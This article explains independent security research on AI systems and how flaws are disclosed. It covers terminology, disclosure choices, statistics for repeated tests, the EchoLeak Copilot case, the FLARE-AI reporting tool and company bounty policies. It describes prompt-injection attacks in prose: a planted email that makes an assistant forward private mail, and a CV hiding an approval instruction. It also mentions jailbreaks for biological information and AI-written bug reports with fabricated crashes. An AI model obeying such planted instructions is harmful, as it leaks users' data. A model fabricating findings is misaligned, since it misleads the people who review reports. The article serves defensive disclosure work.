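# Independent security research on AI systems and its use in regulation and disclosure rules

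## What independent security research and disclosure are

Independent security research on AI systems is the testing of models and products by people who neither work for the developer nor take its direction. Disclosure covers whom those people tell about their results, when, and in how much detail. Both practices, and much of their vocabulary, come from software security, where outsiders have been reporting bugs to manufacturers for about thirty years.

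A graduate student testing an AI assistant that reads and answers email might find that a message from a stranger can make it forward other mail from the same inbox. She can write to the company, alert a government agency, publish what she knows, or tell nobody. If she publishes, users and attackers learn of the weakness at the same time. If she tells only the company, rival assistants with the same weakness remain vulnerable. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists being busy among the perfectly good reasons for doing nothing.

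### The terms

"Flaw" is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys reporting channels and proposes a shared one, applies the word to any conditions or behaviours that let a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. For example, if the developer of a children's story app promises nothing frightening and the app occasionally produces a ghost story, the app has a flaw, even if nobody has attacked it and no child has read the story.

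A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. For example, an assistant has a vulnerability if it lets one user see the titles of another user's chats. Usage varies, though. Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they draw is that security professionals use the first term and safety engineers use the second.

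A behavioural flaw is an undesirable pattern in what a model says or does, and it may have no specific fix. Such flaws range from mild ones, such as praising every poem, however bad, to serious ones, such as deception and bad mental-health advice.

A jailbreak is an attack that uses an input to get a model past its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. A small-scale example is a player finding a phrasing that makes a quiz app's model reveal the answers it was instructed to keep secret. A jailbreak is "universal" if it works across many kinds of harmful request.

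Prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the CV for interview.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which annoys the programmer Simon Willison (2024), who named prompt injection. According to the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has combined a developer's trusted instructions with someone else's untrusted text. For disclosure, the important difference is who gets hurt. A jailbreak is usually a user's attempt to get around the developer's rules, and any harm falls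 on third parties. In prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user, who therefore has good reason to want a warning.

### What the security definition leaves out

The non-profit MITRE manages Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Under CVE's definition, a vulnerability must come from an exploitable weakness and must damage confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody can tamper with the data or the system) or availability (the system keeps running).

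Much of what goes wrong in AI does not clearly breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes a model whose maker claims that it treats demographic groups alike, and whose independent auditor agrees. Somebody later finds bias against a group that the auditor never examined. Nobody has attacked the model, but members of that group need to know about the bias. Jailbreaks are also hard to classify. A jailbreak could be called a breach of integrity because it defeats a control, but it leaves the data and the machine untouched, and the damage happens elsewhere. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The network company Cisco's summary of the updated version describes misuse as a fourth attacker objective, unique to generative AI, which suggests that the first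 three did not cover every kind of attack.

A flaw in a machine-learning model is also harder to prove than a bug in ordinary software, because everybody expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly worthless, and a report of thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data, but a report of an easy, repeatable way round the filter is very valuable. Some other outputs are ones a developer would not accept even once. Most reports fall between these extremes, and whether they show a flaw is a statistical question that a handful of striking screenshots cannot answer. Checking is hard as well, because companies run most consumer models on their own servers and may change them without notice, so a behaviour may disappear within days.

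Cattell and colleagues counted two entries for machine-learning systems in the CVE catalogue of security vulnerabilities. CERT/CC had published a note on a security firm's method of getting past Cylance's machine-learning-based malware detector, but the method had no CVE entry.

### The 2024 proposal

Coordinated flaw disclosure is a proposed reporting process that replaces the term "vulnerability" with "flaw", defined as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer first publishes an extended model card (a document describing a model) that states what the system is for and which known problems the developer will not fix. An outsider then submits sample inputs with the outputs that the system should not have produced. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour violates the card. It may reject the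 report as out of scope or because the samples are unrepresentative. The outsider can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential company data that the outsider cannot see. Once the developer or the panel accepts a report, automatic tests check later versions of the model for the same flaw.

Coordinated flaw disclosure differs from CVE mainly in judging each model against its own model card, whereas CVE applies one definition to every product. This allows reports of bias and bad behaviour, but it also lets developers set the standard, so a model whose card promises little has few flaws by this measure. Cattell and colleagues recognised the problem. They called the card for one early Mistral model too sparse for such a process, and they proposed a "common use" clause that would bring any widespread use of a general-purpose model into scope, whatever its card said. They did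 not specify a threshold for "widespread". They also left developers to run the process, so a company that disliked the panel could presumably stay out.

They planned a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, with real model cards, a vendor to answer reports and a panel to settle disputes. The term has since spread more widely than the process. The 2026 definition by Longpre, Ghosh and colleagues counts breaches of implied policies as well as stated ones, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid responsibility by publishing a model card with little detail. But three of the four company reporting forms they surveyed still accepted only vulnerabilities.

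### Three ways to disclose

Someone who finds a flaw can publish all the details immediately, tell the developer first and publish later, or tell nobody. Each choice depends on a prediction of how attackers and the developer will behave.

Full and immediate disclosure makes the most sense if attackers already know about the flaw, or soon will, and the vendor will not act without public pressure. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, supporters argue that it lets customers defend themselves, demand repairs or buy something else, and lets other researchers check the finding. The argument that customers can defend themselves is weaker for an AI model that runs on the company's servers, because users cannot patch it and often can only stop using it.

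Non-disclosure relies on the opposite assumption, that attackers will not find the flaw if nobody mentions it. Vendors sometimes prefer silence to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and may enforce it with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the researcher to share findings. CERT/CC points out that it is nearly impossible to measure how well silence works, because the cases are hidden by definition.

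Coordinated disclosure sits between the two. The finder tells the developer and keeps the flaw from the public for an agreed period, called the embargo, which is commonly 90 days. This relies on the vendor using the time to fix the flaw and on no attacker finding it in the meantime. Disclosure can also be partial. A vendor may warn only its own customers, or a finder may publish a warning but withhold the technical details.

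The 2017 CERT guide recommended coordinated disclosure. In a passage that the bug-bounty company HackerOne reproduces in *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the guide cites earlier research that neither telling everyone everything nor telling no one anything is best for society. Coordination is a sound default for software, but it is harder to apply to AI because it depends on there being a fix to wait for. David C doubts that there will be one for prompt injection. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, can be prevented because programmers can make the database treat the text strictly as data. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way, so developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never remove it. An embargo that lasts until the company has fixed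 the flaw might therefore never end. A fixed date avoids that problem, though the flaw may still be there when the date arrives.

### Policies, bounties and the role of CERT/CC

A disclosure policy is a company's published rules on what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. A bug bounty is a programme that pays for valid reports. The policy is more basic, and a company can have one without a bounty. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies. The guide puts the policy first and says it should set out the permitted tests, the minimum contents of a report, a time frame for repair and publication, and a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to pursue good-faith researchers. Near the end, it suggests that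 companies consider bounties. A company that pays generous bounties may still restrict disclosure, because payment can come with a condition of silence. The guide advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements and tells companies to check that any outside bounty programme does not use one to prevent disclosure.

When a finder and a company cannot handle a disclosure on their own, a coordinator can help. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It usually advises finders to contact the vendor first. When it receives a report, it forwards it to the affected vendors and includes the finder's name unless the finder objects. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of publishing after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability,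 or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Vendors who disagree can add a statement, which CERT/CC publishes verbatim. CERT/CC can also assign CVE numbers, and it may decline a case.

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that finders who fear retaliation can also use a coordinator to pass on their report without their name. The rationale for CERT/CC's 45-day policy is that, in its experience, people who see no responsible way to disclose a vulnerability often feel forced to publish it to make the vendor act.

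AI makes coordinating disclosure harder. CERT/CC once issued a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Nobody owns the method, the people who devised it could not repair other people's products, and there was no list of the products that used it. A coordinator can help when a flaw belongs to identifiable companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's July 2026 announcement, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and the institute's AI incident team now review reports that arrive through FLARE-AI and can check whether other vendors share the weakness, which the student with the leaky email assistant could hardly do by herself.

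### Degrees of independence

The list below ranks outside researchers from most to least independent, based on how much the developer can steer or suppress their findings.

| Kind of outsider | Tie to the developer | Own stake in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Academics and hobbyists | Often no more than an ordinary user account | Publications, reputation, perhaps a bounty |
| Non-profits | None, unless the developer gives money or special access | Their cause and their donors |
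| Security firms with products to sell | None, unless the developer is a customer | Alarming findings help sales |
| Competitors | None by employment, though they may share suppliers or investors | A rival's embarrassment |
| Government institutes | May need the developer's consent to test unreleased models | Their government's policy |
| Evaluators under contract | The developer pays, sets the task and may control publication | The next contract |

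A researcher can be independent of a developer without being impartial. A competitor, for example, has no obligations to the developer but has the strongest motive to exaggerate. The order in the middle of the independence ranking is debatable, and a university laboratory that depends on a developer's grants belongs well below the top.

Outside researchers' disclosure rules reflect their interests. The University of Twente's *Public Disclosure Statement for Vendors* requires its researchers to contact the vendor immediately and give it 21 days to respond before they set out a publication timeline. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a commercial security firm, allows vendors 120 days, but the firm may give its own customers the details while the vendor is still working on a patch. This early access helps customers defend themselves and gives others a reason to become customers.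 Hired testers are constrained by contract, and CERT/CC reminds them that a non-disclosure agreement may cover what they find.

### Flaws in AI and flaws that AI finds

AI systems also search browsers, operating systems and other ordinary software for vulnerabilities, whereas in the student's case the AI system is the one being tested. In its announcement, Carnegie Mellon University mentions federal calls for better coordination of "AI vulnerability discovery", which could refer to either kind of work.

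The use of AI to find bugs in other software affects the disclosure of AI flaws mainly through timing. As searching for vulnerabilities becomes faster and cheaper, rediscovery becomes more likely, meaning that a second party independently finds a flaw that is still under embargo. CISA's guide already gives rediscovery as a reason to doubt that long embargoes reduce risk.

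## How outside researchers find, document and send in flaws

### Access and choice of target

Most independent researchers have the same access as any customer, either an account on the public product or a paid connection that lets their own programs send requests. They normally cannot see the developer's hidden instructions, the filters around the model or the company's logs, so they have to infer how the system works from its answers, which can be slow. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the security start-up Aim Security spent about three months reverse engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs.

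Researchers can still find serious flaws with only the access a customer has. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an opinion piece in AI Frontiers, cites research by one of its authors, who combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

A sensible target is a system that many people use, or one that holds private data and can act on it. The student's email assistant qualifies because it reads messages from strangers and can send mail. Before testing it, she should check that the company's disclosure policy permits the test and set up two accounts of her own so that no real person's mail leaks. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) contains a checklist for outside testers doing this kind of good-faith work.

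### Repeated trials and chance

A conventional software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps on the same version. A language model normally picks each fragment of its answer partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. To find out how often a behaviour happens, a researcher has to repeat the test, preferably in a new conversation each time, and count how many times the behaviour appears.

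Suppose the student sends her test account a message with planted instructions, asks the assistant to summarise the inbox 20 times, and sees it forward private mail in 6 of them. The observed rate is 30%, but another 20 tries would probably give a different figure. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. Over many such tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Saying that the assistant "leaks mail 30% of the time" is therefore more precise than the evidence allows. "Leaked mail in 6 of 20 tests" is accurate and still describes a serious flaw, because even a 15% rate would be intolerable in an email product. More tries would give a tighter estimate. With 60 leaks in 200 tries, the interval would be about 24% to 37%.

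Rare failures cause the opposite problem. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The headline "Researchers break assistant's defences" would then be true but would leave out nearly 300 failed attempts. A 1% rate matters more when attackers can automate their attempts, since someone with only one chance will probably fail. Companies can also mislead with small samples. A system with a 1% failure rate has about an 82% chance of getting through 20 tries without a failure, so "no failures in 20 attempts" is weak evidence of safety. Even 300 clean tries rule out only rates above roughly 1%.

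Trying many versions of an attack can also make the best one look more effective than it is. If a researcher tries 50 wordings 20 times each, and every wording really works 10% of the time, there is about an 89% chance that at least one will succeed five or more times, an apparent success rate of at least 25%. Researchers can correct for this by running the best wording again and reporting only the new results.

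A good test also needs a comparison. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, set out a strict version for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. The suspicious signal must appear in the vulnerable version, but not in a matched harmless test or in the repaired version, if there is one. The student's harmless test would be the same inbox without the planted instructions. If the assistant still forwards mail, it has a different flaw from the one she thought she had found.

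Volunteers can do this work if someone organises it. The DEF CON trial that Cattell and colleagues planned took place in 2024, and Longpre and colleagues report that participants used a dedicated platform to prepare statistically valid reports.

### Recording the version and settings

A model's name is rarely enough to identify what the researcher tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, an API or another company's product. To repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, version and access route, as well as the user's location, because it can affect which laws apply. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

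A careful researcher also notes the date and time, any settings that control randomness, which tools the model could use, and the full conversation. A session identifier is especially helpful because the company can use it to find the session in its logs.

These records matter because hosted models change without notice. Unlike a tester of ordinary software, a customer of a hosted model usually cannot keep an old version to run again, and may not even see a version number. If the student repeats her test a month later and gets 2 leaks in 20 instead of 6, she cannot conclude that the assistant has improved. If the leak rate had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. Even if the rate has fallen, she does not know whether the company repaired the flaw or made an unrelated change that happened to help. A developer who receives her report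 late has the same difficulty, and may reject a correct report because the behaviour no longer appears.

### Judging who is affected and writing the report

The student also has to consider whether other products share the weakness. She could run the same test on rival assistants, if their policies allow it, or leave that to a coordinator. She should label her explanation of the cause as a guess. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that an outsider often cannot know whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions caused a behaviour.

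A usable report would start with a plain description of what went wrong and what the system should have done instead. It would then give the steps that produced the flaw, the number of attempts and successes, the version details, the evidence, who could be harmed, and when the researcher intends to publish. Harm can be hard to describe because some behavioural flaws look minor in one conversation but serious across a population. The academics gave the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with its user. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, therefore has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society.

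Some evidence should not go into a flaw report. Possessing or sending sexual images of children can be a crime, even when done to report a model that generated them, so researchers need to go to the proper authorities instead of attaching the images.

### EchoLeak, from report to publication

EchoLeak was a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could then pass private information to that outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Goldman's article and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give this chronology:

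| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Security finds the vulnerability and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May 2025 | Microsoft discovers further problems and then completes the fix on its own servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft's advisory and Aim's research become public |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also dates the report to January and the finished patch to May. At least 131 days passed between report and publication, well over the common 90-day period. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the delay was on the "(very) high side", partly because the flaw was new and it took time to find the right Microsoft teams and explain it to them. Aim chose to wait until the repair was complete before publishing.

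Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft said the flaw had not affected them. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows no known exploitation as of 14 June 2025. Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. That is plausible, but victims would have had trouble noticing the attack because it could conceal where its instructions came from.

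Gruss expected other companies' AI agents to have similar weaknesses, and Aim hoped that publication would make their developers "wake up". Unless somebody warned them privately, those developers had to wait until June to learn of the flaw. Aim had a commercial interest in the warning, since it was offering interim protection to clients who used other agents. Gruss was right that the problem was wider than one bug. According to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, Microsoft patched another prompt injection vulnerability in Copilot in 2026, called SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis had found.

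### FLARE-AI and its survey of reporting systems

Unlike Aim, many researchers don't know whom to tell about a flaw. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes two usual outcomes, neither of which ensures a repair: someone emails the developer privately and the flaw is never heard of again, or someone shames the company on social media.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems to find out what people face when they report a flaw. The systems include company forms, government and coordination bodies, 0DIN (Mozilla's bounty platform for AI) and public catalogues of AI failures such as AVID, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database.

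| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Allows anonymity | Allows public disclosure | Coordinates with other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty form | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, content reports | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
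| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only 3 of the 12 organisations allow anonymous reports, while 9 allow public disclosure and 8 have a process for sharing reports with other organisations, though they may not use it much. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. A short form discourages fewer people but may leave out details the recipient needs to reproduce the flaw. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a place to say whether the flaw is already public, which recipients consider critical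 for deciding what to handle first.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, most of which were North American or European. The experts included 14 academics, 9 people from AI developers, and staff of incident databases, coordination bodies and bounty platforms. Researchers wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detailed ones.

FLARE-AI, which the team released on 1 July 2026, is an open-source website that tries to satisfy both groups. A reporter goes through eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions:

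- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the question about abuse material, the form ends the report and gives directions to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers about harm and bad intentions determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The reporter then enters contact details, if willing, and identifies the system. The later fields depend on the earlier answers and cover the impact, a description, evidence, possible policy violations and plans for publication. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The optional ones include session identifiers and statistics from repeated tests.

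In the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report in a format that other organisations' software can read and chooses who should get it. The website suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. For example, a report about a particular model would go to its developer, and a security vulnerability could also go to CERT/CC through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's online system for coordinating cases. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so the reporter keeps control of them and a breach would expose less data.

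Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that sending one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more without their reporting site. At release, however, the site was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tested prototypes by filing real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option. These tests are evidence that people can use the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. No usage figures appear to be public yet.

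### AI-written reports and the burden of checking

Easier reporting helps only if somebody has time to read the reports. Anyone can now have an AI model search software for weaknesses and write up the results. Some of the best evidence on how this affects the people who receive the reports comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. The curl figures cover bugs in ordinary software rather than flaws in AI systems, but the people who receive either kind of report face the same shortage of time.

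At first many AI-written reports were worthless. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that attributed a flaw to a function that did not exist and included a fabricated crash. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, ended the project's bug bounty on 1 February 2026. From about March the reports became much better. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

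Better reports increased the workload, because a long, technically correct report can take hours or days to assess, even if the fix is quick, while an obvious fake can be dismissed quickly. Several people may also run the same tools and submit the same finding. The hardest part is often deciding whether a real bug is also a vulnerability, which AI tools still do poorly. In one April week the curl project received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 11 April 2026. In May a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team spent several hours reducing them to one. A later scan, described in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, produced 45 findings. The team accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last was wrong in a way that mattered, since its suggested fix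 would have created the vulnerability it described.

The costs fall mostly on the recipient. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

Michael Aiello, an OpenAI security executive, said in October 2026 that some maintainers of free software had stopped taking bug reports (Otto, 2026, *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*). He thought most of the reports probably described real bugs, though not necessarily ones worth a maintainer's time. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program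 following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Aiello wants reporters to do more of the work by checking the finding, writing a report one person can read, and paying for the coordination themselves. OpenAI's programme works with maintainers in this way, and by OpenAI's count they had accepted 458 of the 661 patches it had developed and tested. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, doubts that strangers can help much with checking. He argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers can run the same AI tools themselves, so an unknown outsider's report is worth about as much as a model's raw output.

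Valsorda's argument is strongest for open-source code, which everyone can scan, and weaker for behavioural flaws in AI products, because outsiders use those products in settings and languages that the developer never thought to test. Reports of behavioural flaws may also take more work to check, since the developer has to find the right version and repeat the test many times. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs could flood a shared system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of looking for exact copies. Otherwise, a dozen companies that receive the same report could each check it separately.

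Syed and Khan propose a scheme in which AI can help summarise evidence, but a named human must approve each disclosure. The approval lapses if the evidence or the list of recipients changes. Their software accepted all 25 valid test cases and rejected all 650 invalid ones, but they constructed every case themselves, and nobody has tried the scheme on real reports. The scheme would also give the people who check reports more work, and Syed and Khan acknowledge that reviewers can become overloaded.

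## What AI companies accept, pay for and keep confidential

Before sending her report, the student with the leaky email assistant has to find out whether the company accepts such reports, whether it pays for them, and what she must promise in return. Companies differ widely on these points, and one company may run two programmes with nearly opposite rules.

### A survey of 264 companies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the published disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. The companies came from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm, and the search for their policies covered bounty platforms, search engines and company websites. The study found that 96 companies (36%) had no reporting channel, not even a security email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports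 under a published policy without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that build general-purpose models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a reporting channel. This difference makes it harder to report flaws in a product that runs on another company's model. The maker of the email assistant may be unable to repair a model it rents, and the student may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using another developer's model either forward reports to that developer or tell researchers which developer to contact.

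The researchers sorted the companies into three profiles, whose names can mislead. The 46 "proactive" companies explained how they treated AI flaws, but eight of them, including OpenAI at the time, offered only an unpaid reporting channel outside their bounty programs. The 115 "silent" companies took security reports without mentioning AI. Of the 103 "restrictive" companies, 96 had no reporting channel, and only seven had one but expressly refused AI reports.

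A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI flaws, yet the company had patched a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code. Another 49 companies that do not mention AI flaws use platforms such as HackerOne, whose forms now list AI categories. A researcher can file a report there but cannot know whether the company will consider it valid.

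The researchers divided the relevant text in the 48 policies that mentioned AI into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, was 0.82 out of 1), so the coding is probably sound. The bigger limitation is that a published policy is weak evidence of what a company does with a report. The researchers also could not see the rules of private bounties, where companies pay for the most serious jailbreaks, and their data end in August 2025.

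### Which flaws are in scope

The table gives acceptance rates calculated from Piao and colleagues' counts. Each rate covers only the policies that name the flaw.

| Flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Getting round authorisation checks | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
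| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (presenting false statements as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% acceptance rate is based on so few companies that one more accepting jailbreaks would raise it to 36%. The rate also excludes companies whose policies do not mention jailbreaks, which are most of the sample. The three companies that expressly accept jailbreaks make up about 1% of the sample.

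The difference between the top and bottom of the table is still too large to be explained by how the entries were counted. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own property. Google, for example, says it is interested in model extraction because models often contain sensitive intellectual property. Companies are much less willing to accept reports of flaws that harm members of the public or whose victims are hard to identify.

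### The reasons for exclusion

Eight companies excluded some AI flaws because the reports showed too little impact. Google, for example, objects that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That objection is reasonable when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but weak when the model's answer could help someone make a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently recognize this difference, since both pay for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information.

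Seven companies said that the reported behaviour was expected. Piao and colleagues' comparison with spell-checkers supports this view, because nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive text. However, once a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, an easy way round the refusal is hardly expected behaviour. The companies' claim would be easier to judge if developers listed the failures they expect before receiving reports, as Cattell and colleagues proposed with their extended model cards.

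OpenAI wrote that model security issues were poorly suited to bounties because they could not be "fixed directly", and Google has warned that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Both are probably right that no complete fix exists, but this cannot be the main reason for excluding jailbreaks. Prompt injection may be just as impossible to eliminate, yet 10 of the 14 policies that mention it accept it. Companies more likely treat it differently because it harms their own customers. Even a partial fix can be worth paying for, and if no partial fix is possible, users have more need of a warning.

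Five companies cited poor reproducibility, which is a good reason to reject a single screenshot but a weak reason to reject a report that gives the number of attempts and successes. A company can set a minimum success rate instead of excluding the category.

### Comparison with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), which made up less than 10% of incidents.

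This does not prove that the companies have the wrong priorities, because the database relies heavily on news coverage. A chatbot's bigoted remark makes a better news story than the theft of a model, which the owner may never notice or may prefer not to announce. Paying for individual reports might also not have prevented the incidents. Piao and colleagues recommend separate safety reporting, monitoring of trends, and sharing data so that outsiders can study the harm. They do not ask companies to add every harmful answer to their bounties, and their measures seem a better fit for a flaw such as sycophancy.

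Academic security research has much the same emphasis as company policies. More than half of the papers in the comparison, all from four security conferences, were about model-level attacks such as adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction. Companies were slower to act on these attacks. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company expressly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies may have accepted some of these reports earlier under general terms, so seven years is an upper estimate of the delay. Individual dates in the policy history are also uncertain. Piao and colleagues say that Asana, a maker of work-management software, added prompt injection to its policy in 2020, about two years before Willison named the attack.

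### What companies pay

Only 33 of the bounty programmes in the survey published their rewards for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same price list as for ordinary vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary vulnerability.

In March 2026, OpenAI widened what it pays for by opening a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that might not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent or leaks the user's data, as long as the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI may make an exception for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

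The 50% rule keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes serious flaws. If the student's email assistant were an OpenAI product, her 6 leaks in 20 tests would not qualify, because that is a rate of only 30%. At that rate, an attacker who sends two messages has a 51% chance of causing at least one leak, assuming the attempts are independent.

SecurityWeek reports that the top reward for these safety reports is $7,500. Pogorelec (2026) reports that exceptional critical findings in conventional security can now earn about 23 times as much (*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI's reward for a universal jailbreak in biology is $50,000. These figures do not directly measure how much OpenAI cares about each risk, because a bounty also has to reflect how hard a flaw is to find and what a criminal might pay for it. But they give skilled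 researchers a financial reason to look for conventional vulnerabilities first.

### The biological-risk bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic run private bounties for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. Applicants must be accepted and sign an NDA before taking part.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, so a second successful finder had no guaranteed payment. OpenAI could also pay smaller sums for partial success at its discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme continuous, starting with GPT-5.6.

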